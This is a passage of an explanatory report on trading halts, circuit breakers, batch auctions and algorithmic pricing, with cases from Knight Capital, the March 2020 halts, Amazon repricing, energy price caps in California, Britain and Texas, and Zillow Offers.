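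Just before the swing, a wave of cancelled orders also made the futures exchange take longer to process messages. Aquilina and colleagues described this kind of backlog, but the staff could not say whether it helped cause the swing. The staff also found that firms were trading with themselves more often than usual, with no known effect on the price.

Platforms for trading the bonds themselves had no circuit breakers, and trading continued without interruption, yet the price recovered within minutes. A rebound after a pause, such as that of S&P 500 futures in 2010, is therefore weaker evidence that the pause caused the recovery.

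### How the safeguards failed

| Case | How the safeguard failed | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Staff did not act on warnings, and no limit was connected to the order program | 89 minutes of warnings, then 45 minutes of trading | Loss of over $460 million |
| Citigroup, 2022 | The trader overrode warnings, monitoring teams did not react, and the London desk had no basket limit | 14 minutes | $1.4 billion of mistaken sales; loss of $48 million |
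| US exchange-traded funds, 2015 | Late openings hid the value of funds' holdings, and pauses probably delayed some recoveries | Five-minute pauses, mostly in the morning | 1,278 pauses |
| Sterling, 2016 | The halt covered futures but not the larger currency market | About four minutes of restricted futures trading | Fall of about 9 per cent, mostly reversed |
| China, 2016 | The second limit was close to the first, which gave investors a reason to hurry | Market closed 2 to 6 minutes after reopening | Two early closures in four days |
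| Crypto, 2025 | Forced sales continued with no common halt | Most of the fall within about an hour | Over $19 billion of liquidations; total disputed |
| US government bonds, 2014 | No clear failure; offers to trade had become scarce | 12 minutes | Yield fell 0.16 points and rebounded |

These cases do not show how often such safeguards fail, because regulators investigate large losses and strange prices but rarely write reports about typing errors that a limit stopped. Even at Citigroup, controls blocked $255 billion of the mistaken order before it reached the selling program. Estimating a failure rate would require counting every time a limit or halt was needed, including the times it worked. The programs at Knight and Citigroup also followed fixed rules, so their failures are only indirect evidence about AI agents.

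## Statistical studies of trading halts and deliberate delays

Nobody can tell from one crash what prices would have done without a halt. Studies of hundreds or thousands of halts give better evidence, but automatic halts occur only when prices are already moving violently. Suppose a share's volatility (how much its price varies) is six times its normal level just before a pause and three times normal afterwards, and would have been four times normal without the pause. A comparison with an ordinary day would suggest that the pause tripled volatility, while a comparison with the minutes before would suggest that the pause halved it. The pause actually reduced volatility by a quarter, but a researcher could find this only by comparing the share with one that had the same shock and kept trading. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from how they choose that comparison.

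### Current US rules

US exchanges stop trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below its previous close, and again if it falls 13 per cent. Each halt can happen only once a day, and only before 3.25 p.m. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The SEC approved these levels as a pilot in 2012 and made them permanent in 2022. The exchanges test the system together every year, and MIAX's *Market Wide Circuit Breaker Testing and Member Designation Standards* (2026) announced the latest test.

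The levels that trigger a halt have moved up and down since 1988, as the New York Stock Exchange recounts in a notice in the Federal Register (2021). The first halt originally required a fall of about 12 per cent. On 27 October 1997, under narrower limits, a fall of 4.5 per cent halted trading for half an hour, and a second limit closed the market for the day 24 minutes after it reopened. The exchanges decided that these limits were too sensitive and replaced them with 10, 20 and 30 per cent. After the crash of May 2010 stopped just short of 10 per cent, they adopted the present levels. The exchanges made each revision in response to the previous episode, without basing it on an estimate of which level works best.

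According to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), the price band for single shares is 5 per cent for large companies and heavily traded funds, and 10 per cent for most others. It is wider for shares priced at $3 or less. The 15-second countdown to a pause starts when the best offer to buy reaches the top of the band or the best offer to sell reaches the bottom, and it ends without a pause if traders fill or cancel that offer in time.

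The countdown started 97,195 times in 2025, but led to a pause in only 11 per cent of cases. The 10,763 pauses, about 43 a day across some 10,800 shares and funds, were up from 8,787 in 2024. Researchers therefore have many single-share pauses to study but few market-wide halts, which occurred on only five days between 1988 and 2021.

The main change in 2026 concerns overnight trading. Walia reports in *Why 23-Hour Trading Won't Upend Securities Event Studies* (2026) that five exchanges had conditional approval to trade from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. starting on 6 December. The daytime price bands do not cover those hours, so the SEC approved temporary overnight bands of 20 per cent in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). The bands are calculated from two prices, the official close and the last trade in the early evening. If a share closes at $50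 and then trades at $46, it cannot trade overnight below $36.80 or above $60.

These overnight bands do not trigger automatic pauses. The exchange that lists a share may halt it, and it then stays closed until the overnight session ends. That is sensible when few traders are awake to take part in a reopening auction. But the bands stay fixed all night, so a large company's share could fall almost 20 per cent within seconds without a pause. Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026) reports that SEC staff put overnight trading at only about 0.9 per cent of share volume, but that it had more than quadrupled in a year.

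### The magnet effect

A halt can affect prices before it happens, as Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). An investor who must sell today would normally spread her sales over the afternoon to avoid pushing the price down. If the price is close to the limit that triggers a halt, she may be unable to sell later, so she sells everything now. Buyers may also withdraw their orders because they don't want to be stuck with shares during a halt. Both reactions push the price towards the limit.

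Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) show in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that the prospect of a trading halt can push prices down even if nobody panics. Suppose an investor bought half her shares with borrowed money. While the market is open, she can sell a few shares whenever the price falls to keep her debt under control. During a halt she cannot, and the price may be much lower when trading resumes. She therefore sells shares to repay her debt before the halt. Other borrowers do the same, and the price has to fall until more cautious investors are willing to hold the shares without borrowing.

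In this model, volatility rises steeply as the market nears the limit, which by itself makes a halt more likely. If an index is 2 per cent above the limit and moves at random with a standard deviation of 1 per cent an hour, its chance of touching the limit within an hour is about 5 per cent. If the standard deviation rises to 1.5 per cent, the chance is about 18 per cent, even though the index is still as likely to rise as to fall.

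In the model, a halt's effect on investors' welfare depends on why they trade, according to the article's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023). A halt does harm when it prevents investors from sharing risks, for example by stopping a retired couple from selling shares to younger investors who can better afford a loss. It can help when investors trade on mistaken beliefs. Regulators cannot easily tell these motives apart while prices are falling.

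*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* argues, also from theory, that halting trade at a set level of volatility has a smaller magnet effect than halting it at a set price. Investors would not know the exact price at which trading would halt. But they can measure volatility, so some might still hurry to trade as it rises.

Chen and colleagues report that their data support the model. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found a related effect in a sample of shares that rose to their individual price ceilings during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull of the ceiling was six times as strong when the market index came within 3 per cent of the level that triggers a trading halt. The sample is small, but the finding suggests that two sets of limits can reinforce each other, much as two closely spaced limits may have done in China in January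 2016.

### Single-share pauses in large samples

Three studies of pauses in trading a single share reach partly opposite results. *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) uses detailed records of the Nasdaq order book. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) uses data from the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator. *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (Kasahara and Yamada, 2026) covers Tokyo.

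| Study | Sample | Comparison | Result after the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hautsch and Horvath | 1,513 pauses on Nasdaq, June 2010 to June 2014 | Similar price moves in the same shares before the US had such pauses | Higher volatility and wider spreads |
| Guillaumie and colleagues | Halts in a sample of 10,000 shares and other instruments on EU venues, April to December 2016 | Trading before the halt | Lower volatility but wider spreads |
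| Kasahara and Yamada | The 500 most valuable listings in Tokyo, January 2014 to March 2021, with about 78,000 pauses at the morning opening | Shares whose pause limits happened to be further away in percentage terms | Lower volatility and narrower spreads |

The European result is the hardest to interpret because volatility usually falls after a peak, with or without a halt. Lower volatility after a halt is therefore weak evidence that the halt calmed the market. The wider spreads are more informative, since they mean trading remained expensive after prices had steadied.

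Hautsch and Horvath also found that once the rule existed, more traders posted orders against a rapid price move before a pause, apparently because they expected the pause to protect them if the move continued. But volatility and trading volume rose as well, both before the pause and for up to 30 minutes afterwards, which is what the magnet effect would produce. The pause therefore did not calm the market, but it did help the market find a new price, since orders that traders placed during the pause were a good guide to later prices.

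The weak point of this comparison is that it uses data from two different periods. Hautsch and Horvath checked that volatility and liquidity were similar before and after the rule took effect, but Kasahara and Yamada object that other things may have changed, such as who was trading and how much of the trading was high-frequency.

They avoid this problem by using the Tokyo rules, which set the limits in yen rather than percentages. A ¥30 limit, for example, is 3 per cent of a ¥1,000 share but only 2 per cent of a ¥1,500 share. If bad news lowers both by 2.5 per cent, trading pauses only in the more expensive share. A share's price level has little to do with how it should react to the news, so the cheaper share shows roughly what would have happened to the other without a pause.

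Kasahara and Yamada also observed how the pauses worked. On 13 March 2020, the orders for Toyota shares at the 9 a.m. opening implied a price of ¥5,850, well below the permitted range. The exchange delayed the opening and widened the range every three minutes while traders continued to place orders. New buy orders raised the price, and trading began nine minutes late at ¥5,926. A Tokyo pause can end as soon as new buy orders bring the price back into the range, and the median pause lasted three minutes. A US pause lasts at least five minutes, even if buyers return within seconds.

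The Tokyo study better isolates the effect of one pause, but it cannot measure the magnet effect, because the paused and unpaused shares traded under the same rule and fear of a pause affected both. Hautsch and Horvath's comparison includes that fear. A regulator deciding whether to have pauses at all needs to know about the magnet effect. A regulator who is only considering a small change to a limit can rely more on the Tokyo study.

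The Tokyo result also comes from milder conditions. Most of the pauses happened at the morning opening and followed moves of a few per cent, whereas US limits are usually 5 or 10 per cent. The benefit was greatest for shares that few people trade. It was smaller in the conditions that most resemble a crash, when very volatile shares had recently lost value, and particularly when the whole market was falling.

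Earlier US research had a similar comparison problem. Kasahara and Yamada report that Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994) compared halts on the New York Stock Exchange with "pseudo-halts", periods when the same share's price moved similarly but trading continued. Volume and volatility were higher after the real halts. But exchange staff chose when to halt trading, often because news was coming, so the real halts may have followed more important events.

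Pausing trading in one share can also affect others. *Intraday Rallies and Crashes* examined the first US single-share pauses and found effects on related shares that kept trading. An arbitrager who holds two similar shares and cannot sell the paused one may sell the other. A study that looks only at the paused share would miss these effects.

### The four halts of March 2020

The market-wide halt in its present form has stopped trading four times, all during the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. The figures in the table come from the Federal Register notice.

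| Date | Time when the S&P 500 was down 7% | Deepest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9.34.13 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9.35.44 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9.30.01 a.m. | 12.2% | 12% |
| 18 March | 12.56.17 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

A working group of exchanges and trading firms compared second-to-second changes in quoted prices on the days when trading was halted with those in January 2020 and on the other days between 24 February and 1 May. After trading resumed, these changes soon fell to about the level of the other turbulent days, and for exchange-traded funds to nearly the level of January. All S&P 500 shares reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Opening and reopening auctions together were about as large as January's opening auctions, so buyers and sellers were still trading. The group concluded that the halts seemed to have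 calmed the market without doing harm.

There is good evidence that the halts did no obvious harm, but not that they calmed the market. The index did not fall 7 per cent on any of the comparison days, so those days cannot show how 9 March would have gone without a halt. Quoted prices also tend to swing most in the first minutes of a trading day, when three of the four halts began, so some of the later calm would probably have come anyway.

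The working group found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7 or 13 per cent. It argued, among other things, that the index fell further after every halt and stopped falling at different levels, none of them close to a trigger except on 16 March. On 11 March, the index fell by 6.07 per cent and then rose.

Those days could hardly have revealed a magnet effect, though. On 16 March, the index passed the 7 per cent limit one second after the opening, because investors had already reacted to the news overnight. On 9 and 12 March, it reached the limit in less than six minutes. Only on 18 March did it approach the limit slowly, over about two hours. Two slow approaches, only one of which ended in a halt, are too few to test the theory. The group also consisted largely of the organisations that run the halts, which is a reason to want an independent test.

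The halts also reached the futures market about a minute late each time, because the Chicago Mercantile Exchange did not receive the automatic signal that stopped share trading. Its staff had to join a conference call and stop futures trading by hand. In those minutes, traders bought and sold about 4,400 futures and options contracts, and the exchange cancelled none of these trades.

In March 2020, over 28 per cent of shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq had at least one single-share pause, compared with 1.4 per cent in January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. When so many shares pause, traders find it harder to value the funds and indices that contain them, as happened in August 2015.

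### Frequent batch auctions

Halts slow trading only in emergencies. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed slowing it by a fraction of a second at all times. They would replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, held perhaps ten times a second, in which all matched orders trade at a single price.

The auctions are meant to end the races for outdated orders. Suppose a market maker offers 1,000 shares at £10.01, and news then raises their value to £10.05. In a continuous market, the fastest trader buys them before the market maker can cancel the offer, and gains £40. The market maker has to recover such losses by charging other investors a wider spread.

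In a batch auction, the market maker usually has time to cancel. Suppose he fails to do so, and these orders are waiting when the interval ends:

| Trader | Order | Worst acceptable price |
|---|---|---|
| Market maker | Sell 1,000 | £10.01 |
| Pension fund | Sell 400 | Any price |
| Fast trader A | Buy 1,000 | £10.05 |
| Fast trader B | Buy 1,000 | £10.05 |

At any price from £10.01 to £10.05, the two buyers want 2,000 shares and the sellers offer 1,400. Above £10.05, nobody wants to buy. The auction price is therefore £10.05, and each buyer gets 700 shares. The market maker receives the full new value and loses nothing. Trader A could have bid less, but then B would have outbid her. The traders compete on price, and it doesn't matter which order arrived first. (This protection requires at least two traders to react to the news. If A were alone, she could still buy cheaply.)

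Speed would still matter for news that arrives just before an interval ends. A trader who is 10 microseconds faster than the market maker has an advantage only if the news arrives within a 10-microsecond window near the end of the interval. With intervals of a tenth of a second, that happens in one case in 10,000.

Budish and his co-authors supported the proposal with data on S&P 500 futures and SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Their prices should move together, but one often moves slightly before the other, which briefly leaves a profitable gap. Faster machines cut the median duration of these gaps from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit from a gap barely changed.

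In their London study, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill estimated how much winning these races was worth. The average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change). But together the races cost about 0.005 per cent of the value of all trading, or about £50 on £1 million of shares. If other stock markets resemble London's, the total is around $5 billion a year worldwide. Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the races won and lost. These figures measure a steady cost to investors and do not show that the races make crashes more likely.

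Batch auctions would slow an amplifying feedback loop, but not enough for a person to keep up. With ten auctions a second, each round of action and response would take at least a tenth of a second, over 500 times as long as London's 180 microseconds. If a supervisor needed five minutes to act, up to 3,000 rounds would pass first, instead of about 1.7 million.

Auctions may also work better than continuous trading under stress. Kasahara and Yamada cite a theoretical result by Ananth Madhavan (1992) that periodic auctions can keep working when traders have such unequal information that continuous trading breaks down. Many trading pauses end with an auction for a similar reason. But if everyone wants to sell, an auction produces a very low price or no trade at all.

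### Speed bumps and the change in Taiwan

A few exchanges have tried a smaller change. IEX, a US exchange, sends all incoming orders through a long coil of optical fibre that delays each by 350 microseconds. During the delay, the exchange can update certain orders whose price follows the wider market, so that faster traders cannot trade against them at an old price.

In September 2015, the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a delay of one to three milliseconds, mainly for traders who wanted to trade immediately. Market makers could post and cancel certain orders without the delay. If a large buyer sent orders to several exchanges, market makers on Alpha could see the trades elsewhere and cancel their own orders before the buyer's order arrived.

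Researchers disagree about the effects of Alpha's delay. *The Value of a Millisecond*, by Chen, Foley and co-authors, found that the delay helped market makers on Alpha but made trading more expensive in the market as a whole, because it left other exchanges with more of the well-informed orders. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges*, by Anderson, Andrews and co-authors at the Bank of Canada, found no evidence of a change in overall trading costs. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so neither study could isolate the delay's effect. In both accounts, what matters most is whom a delay protects, and an exchange that slows only one side may move costs to its competitors.

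Taiwan made the opposite change on 23 March 2020, when the Taiwan Stock Exchange replaced its daytime auctions, held about every five seconds, with continuous trading. The switch came five days after the last of the four US halts, when the pandemic was changing spreads and volatility everywhere, so a before-and-after comparison would mostly measure the crisis. A better test would compare Taiwanese shares with similar shares on exchanges that kept their rules. Even then, the switch would be weak evidence about the tenth-of-a-second auctions that Budish and his co-authors proposed, because Taiwan's intervals were about 50 times as long and investors notice a five-second wait.

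### The case for speed

The same machines that race to trade at old prices also update prices quickly, which can make trading cheaper. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld tested this in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011). In 2003, the New York Stock Exchange began to publish new best prices automatically, which staff had previously done by hand, so trading programs could react to changes sooner. The exchange introduced the system in stages, so the researchers could compare shares that already had it with shares that did not yet have it.

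Algorithmic trading increased in the shares that had the new system, and the spreads of large companies' shares narrowed. Market makers also lost less to better-informed traders, probably because their programs could change outdated prices before anyone took advantage of them. The staged introduction makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of years with more and less algorithmic trading. But share prices were mostly rising at the time, and the researchers cautioned that the benefits might not hold in a turbulent or falling market. The effect was much less clear for smaller companies.

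In *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (2018), Jonathan Brogaard and co-authors studied the most extreme ten-second price changes, using Nasdaq records from 2008 and 2009 that identified high-frequency firms. On average, these firms traded against the move and so slowed it, and the study found little evidence that they had caused it. But when several shares made extreme moves at once, the firms took more liquidity than they supplied.

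A high-frequency firm can absorb a sudden sale of one company's shares because it can offset the risk with positions in others. When many shares fall together, its losses add up and it has to reduce its holdings, as such firms did in the futures market in May 2010. A pause in a single company's shares may therefore shut out traders who would have steadied the price, while a market-wide halt is more likely to come when those traders have also begun to sell.

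## Records from retail, electricity and housing: fast decisions tied to slow commitments

Online shops have no trading halts, so the only limits on a seller's pricing software are usually those the seller sets. In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon seem to have set no maximum price. The biologist Michael Eisen reports in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that a colleague looking for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, found two new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

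### Two booksellers and a missing limit

Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each rule made some sense by itself. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Eisen's guess is that bordeebook did not own a copy and meant to buy one elsewhere if a customer ordered it, so it needed a margin. The two rules together multiplied both prices every day by

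0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

The prices rose almost 27 per cent a day, doubling about every three days. On 18 April, ten rounds after the colleague's search, bordeebook's copy cost $23.7 million. Somebody then noticed, and the next day profnath's price was $106.23. In response, bordeebook's program lowered its price to $134.97.

Under the same two rules, the price would have taken about 51 days to climb from $134.97 back to its peak. The table shows what different safeguards would have done in that time.

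| Safeguard | bordeebook's price |
|---|---|
| None | About $25 million after 51 days |
| A person checks once a month | About $169,000 at the first check |
| A person checks once a week | About $710 at the first check |
| No rise of more than 10 per cent a day | About $17,400 after 51 days, and still rising |
| A maximum price of $200 | At most $200 |

A maximum price in either program would have stopped both prices from rising. If bordeebook's program had capped its price at $200, profnath's would have settled at $199.66. If profnath's had capped its price at $200, bordeebook's would have settled at about $254. A limit on the daily increase only slows the loop, which helps if somebody checks the price in the meantime.

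This loop repeated once a day, so its owners had far more time to react than anyone at Knight Capital, but they apparently didn't check it for weeks. It did little harm because fifteen used copies were on sale from $35.54. Eisen thought there were probably other cases. Most pricing software doesn't send prices spiralling upwards, and its effect on ordinary prices matters more to shoppers.

### Retailers that reprice at different speeds

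Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices of allergy medicines from five large US online retailers between April 2018 and October 2019, about 3.6 million observations. Two retailers could change a price within the hour, one changed prices only in the early morning, and two changed them just after midnight on Sundays.

| Retailer | How often it can reprice | Average price of the same product, compared with retailer A |
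|---|---|---|
| A | Within the hour | – |
| B | Within the hour | 7% higher |
| C | Daily | 10% higher |
| D | Weekly | 28% higher |
| E | Weekly | 33% higher |

To find out whether the fast retailers were reacting to the slow ones, Brown and MacKay compared weeks in which retailer D changed a product's price with weeks in which it left the price alone. In the three days after a change, retailer A repriced that product 13 per cent more often than usual, and retailer B 34 per cent more often. Their reactions took two or three days, even though both could reprice within the hour, perhaps because gathering competitors' prices takes time. (Old information and slow repricing are separate delays. Tadigotla (2026), in *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?*, varied both in a small simulation, but the results were too imprecise to show whether either delay changes the effect of the other.)

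When one firm can change its prices faster than another, both firms' prices can rise without any agreement between them. Suppose two shops sell the same tablets, which for simplicity cost them nothing. Each shop sells 100 packs a week, minus two for every dollar of its own price, plus one for every dollar of the other's. If they choose prices at the same time, both charge $33.33. Suppose instead that one shop sets its price on Sunday and the other responds within the hour. The slow shop knows that a cut would win few customers, because the fast shop would cut too. It therefore charges $35.71, and the fast shop's best response is $33.93. Both shops earn more than when they chose at the same time, and the fast shop gains more than the slow one.

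The prices in this example are stable, but customers pay more. Using a model fitted to the five retailers, Brown and MacKay estimate that the retailers' pricing technology raised average prices by 5 per cent and profits by 10 per cent, compared with a market in which all five set prices at the same time. That estimate depends on the model. The differences in the table are observed, but they may partly have other causes, such as customers who prefer a particular pharmacy and don't compare prices.

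A fast firm may also be able to push prices up deliberately. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, model a firm that commits to a program that undercuts a slower competitor whenever the competitor charges less than a target price. The competitor then earns the most by charging the target price, even if it considers only this week's profit. In some cases, customers are worse off than if the two firms had formed a cartel.

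Sellers can buy faster repricing. In a letter to the UK competition authority, MacKay and Brown noted that one software company charged $249 a month to react to competitors within 90 seconds, and $79 to reprice hourly. Slowing down a single firm may not help customers, though. Brown and MacKay cite a study of a fuel retailer that lost quick access to competitors' prices under a legal settlement. The study found that unequal speeds raised prices.

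### German fuel stations

Prices can also rise when every seller changes prices quickly. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies German fuel stations, which must report every price change to a public database. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017, but no record shows which stations bought it.

Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* how they inferred adoption. They looked for sudden changes in how many times a day a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to the oil price and to the weather. If at least two of these four habits changed within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About a fifth of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

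Stations might adopt software when their margins are changing for some other reason. Assad and her co-authors therefore relied on the adoption rate across a station's brand, which reflects decisions at headquarters more than local conditions. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent on average, but had no such effect at stations without a local competitor. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, in which case the increase was almost 40 per cent. In an earlier version of the study, the estimates were 9 per cent on average and 28 per cent in two-station areas where both adopted, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

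These are changes in margins, which are a small part of the price of fuel. If a station earns 8 cents on a litre that sells for €1.40, a 40 per cent increase in its margin adds about 3 cents to the price.

After adoption, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut at once, but no more likely to follow a rise. A station that cuts its price to attract drivers gains nothing if its neighbour does the same within minutes, so neither has much reason to cut, and the price stays steady at a level that suits the sellers. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any fuel brand or software firm broke competition law, and in most countries firms may respond to each other's public prices.

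### When repricing software lowers prices

Repricing software has both lowered and raised prices on Amazon. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that sellers who started using it cut their own prices by about 17 per cent and that market prices fell by almost 10 per cent, as one would expect if each program undercuts the others. Software firms then developed "resetting" strategies, which sellers use to raise their prices regularly so that competitors might follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, a reset strategy eventually raised prices by 11.4 per cent. The price cycles created by resetting were still rare in the data.

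Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher* reports a study based on repeated Amazon searches for nearly 2,400 products. Prices fell in categories where pricing software was widespread and shoppers considered few options.

The settings that software firms offer may help explain the difference. In an experiment reported in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026), participants designed pricing rules on a dashboard like those sold to Amazon sellers, and the rules then competed in pairs for 50 rounds. The researchers tested features such as ready-made rules and warnings about price wars, and most versions raised prices. Prices were highest when the dashboard offered a rule that copied the competitor's last price. Advice from a language model did not raise them further. Participants mostly started from higher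 prices and chose less aggressive rules, so the rise came from choices people made before the programs began setting prices.

### California's frozen electricity prices

A shop can correct a bad price the next day, but an electricity supplier may have promised its customers a fixed price for a year while its own costs change every hour. Three energy crises show how a contract or a regulation determines who bears the difference.

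When California opened its electricity market to competition in the late 1990s, it froze retail prices 10 per cent below their old level, according to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The state's utilities had to buy much of their power on a wholesale market where prices changed hourly. According to the Hoover Institution, they also had to sell at least half of their generating capacity and could not use long-term contracts to fix the price of the power they bought. Harvard Magazine's *The California Meltdown* (2001) describes this position as selling long and buying short.

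Wholesale prices were low for two years, so the arrangement looked safe. Then they rose by 500 per cent between the second half of 1999 and the second half of 2000, according to Joskow (2001), in *California's Electricity Crisis*. In the first four months of 2001 they averaged over $300 a megawatt-hour, ten times their level in 1998 and 1999. A utility that collects $60 from customers for a megawatt-hour and pays $300 for it loses $240. If it serves four million households that each use half a megawatt-hour a month, it loses $480 million a month. (The $60 and the number of households are illustrative.)

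The frozen price buffered households only while the utilities could borrow. In January 2001, the two largest became effectively insolvent and stopped paying for power. NBER's *California's Failed Electric Power Industry Reforms* adds that generators then refused to supply them. Because their price had not changed, households had no reason to use less electricity, so the freeze also removed a check on demand when the state was short of power.

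California took over buying power and spent roughly $8 billion on it between January and May 2001. It also signed contracts for about $50 billion of power, some lasting as long as 20 years. Such contracts would have helped the utilities in 1999, when power was cheap, but the state signed them near the peak in wholesale prices, which fell within months. Customers paid through retail price increases of 30 to 40 per cent and continued paying for the contracts for years afterwards.

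San Diego's utility bought power in the same market, but its freeze had already ended in 1999, so it passed wholesale prices on to customers. Bills roughly doubled in the summer of 2000, and the state legislature soon capped them again. The utility was never in the same danger as the other two, but its customers had no time to prepare.

Fixed retail prices were only part of the cause of the crisis. Power was also scarce, and some sellers used the shortage to push prices higher. Severin Borenstein argues in *The Trouble With Electricity Markets* that demand for electricity hardly responds to price and that power is very expensive to store, so the market swings between surplus and shortage. He recommends long-term wholesale contracts and retail prices that give customers a reason to use less when power is scarce.

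### British energy suppliers in 2021

British suppliers could buy energy in advance, but many still failed. Since 2019, the regulator Ofgem had capped the price of standard household tariffs. In 2021 it reset the cap every six months, using wholesale prices from the preceding months. From October 2021, the cap was £1,277 a year for a typical household. By then wholesale gas cost several times as much as it had in the spring, and Ofgem would not raise the cap until April.

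Suppose the cap allows a supplier £500 a year for a customer's energy, which now costs £1,000 to buy. The supplier loses almost £10 a week on each customer. If it has £50 of capital per customer, it is insolvent after five weeks, and the next reset may be five months away. A supplier that had bought the winter's gas in the spring would have lost nothing on those customers. But customers whose fixed deals ended moved to the capped tariff because it was the cheapest on the market, so even a careful supplier could have more customers on that tariff than it had bought gas for.

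Between July 2021 and May 2022, 29 suppliers with about four million household customers failed. Nobody's gas was cut off, because Ofgem moved the customers of most failed suppliers to other companies and the government paid to keep Bulb, the largest, running. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, put the cost of the other failures at £2.7 billion, or about £94 for each household in the country, including those that had chosen cautious suppliers.

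The price cap delayed the shock, and households had a winter's warning before the cap rose by 54 per cent, to £1,971, in April 2022. In October 2022 Ofgem began resetting the cap every three months. A shorter interval reduces the loss a supplier can build up before the next reset, but it also gives households less time before they have to pay higher prices.

### Texas households on the wholesale price

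Some Texas households had no fixed electricity price. Griddy, a retailer with about 29,000 customers, charged $9.99 a month and passed on the wholesale price, which changed every few minutes. This was usually cheap. In February 2021, a winter storm cut off gas supplies and shut down power stations, and the wholesale price stayed at or near its legal maximum of $9,000 a megawatt-hour, or $9 a kilowatt-hour, for about four days.

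A household that uses 50 kilowatt-hours a day pays about $6 a day at an ordinary price of 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. At $9 per kilowatt-hour, it pays $450 a day, or $1,800 over four days. Some Griddy customers with electric heating received bills of several thousand dollars, and the company charged many of their cards automatically. Griddy had advised its customers to switch to another retailer before the storm, but switching took days while the price could rise in minutes, and some customers could not find a retailer that would take them in time.

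In theory, Griddy's customers had the best reason in the state to use less electricity. The price signal reached them quickly and many turned things off, but they could do little more because nobody can safely stop heating a house in freezing weather.

Most Texans were on fixed tariffs, so their suppliers bore the loss first. Brazos Electric, the state's largest power co-operative, filed for bankruptcy after receiving bills of about $2 billion. Griddy also went bankrupt, and a settlement cancelled about $29 million of unpaid bills. Later that year, Texas banned tariffs like Griddy's for households.

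| Case | Price to the household | Who bore the risk first | Who paid in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2000–2001 | Frozen | Utilities | The state, then customers over many years |
| Britain, 2021–2022 | Capped and reset every six months | Suppliers | All customers, and taxpayers for Bulb |
| Texas, fixed tariffs, 2021 | Fixed by contract | Retailers and co-operatives | Partly creditors and customers, through later bills |
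| Texas, Griddy, 2021 | Wholesale price | Households | Households, and Griddy's creditors for unpaid bills |

A contract can protect a household from high wholesale electricity prices without hiding them. For example, a customer might buy 50 kilowatt-hours a day in advance at 12 cents each, then buy or sell any difference at the wholesale price. If that price rises to $9 per kilowatt-hour, she still pays only $6 for the day if she uses all 50. If she uses 30, she pays the same $6 but receives $180 for the other 20. She has a strong reason to use less, but heating her home won't wipe out her savings if she stays within the 50 kilowatt-hours. The risk passes to the seller, which helps only if the seller has bought power in advance or owns a power station.

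### Zillow's homes

In 2018 the US property website Zillow started Zillow Offers, a business that used software to estimate a home's value and made the owner a cash offer, often within days. Zillow then renovated the homes it bought and tried to resell them at a small profit, so it had to forecast prices several months ahead.

Suppose the company pays $400,000 for a house, spends $16,000 on repairs and selling costs, and expects to sell it for $424,000, a profit of $8,000. If the house sells for 4 per cent less than expected, the company loses about $9,000. One such loss is harmless, but the company learns of its forecasting error only when the house sells. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021, about 105 a day. At that rate, a company that waits four months for its first resale prices will have bought more than 12,000 homes using the same faulty forecast.

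Zillow sold only 3,032 homes that quarter. On 18 October, it stopped making new offers and blamed a shortage of workers to renovate homes. On 2 November, it announced that it would close the business. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million, or about $31,000 for each of the 9,790 it owned at the end of September. It had also agreed to buy more than 8,000 others. As with goods on order in the beer game, these purchases kept going through after the company had decided to stop buying.

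Zillow's managers contributed to the problem along with the software. They wanted to grow quickly and catch up with Opendoor, a larger competitor, and they chose how many homes to buy. Opendoor kept buying homes and lost $928 million in the third quarter of 2022, after mortgage rates had risen. Both companies needed to limit purchases based on how many homes they could renovate and sell. If Zillow had capped its unsold homes at 5,000, for example, its purchases would have slowed automatically when renovations fell behind, months before resale prices showed that it was paying too much.

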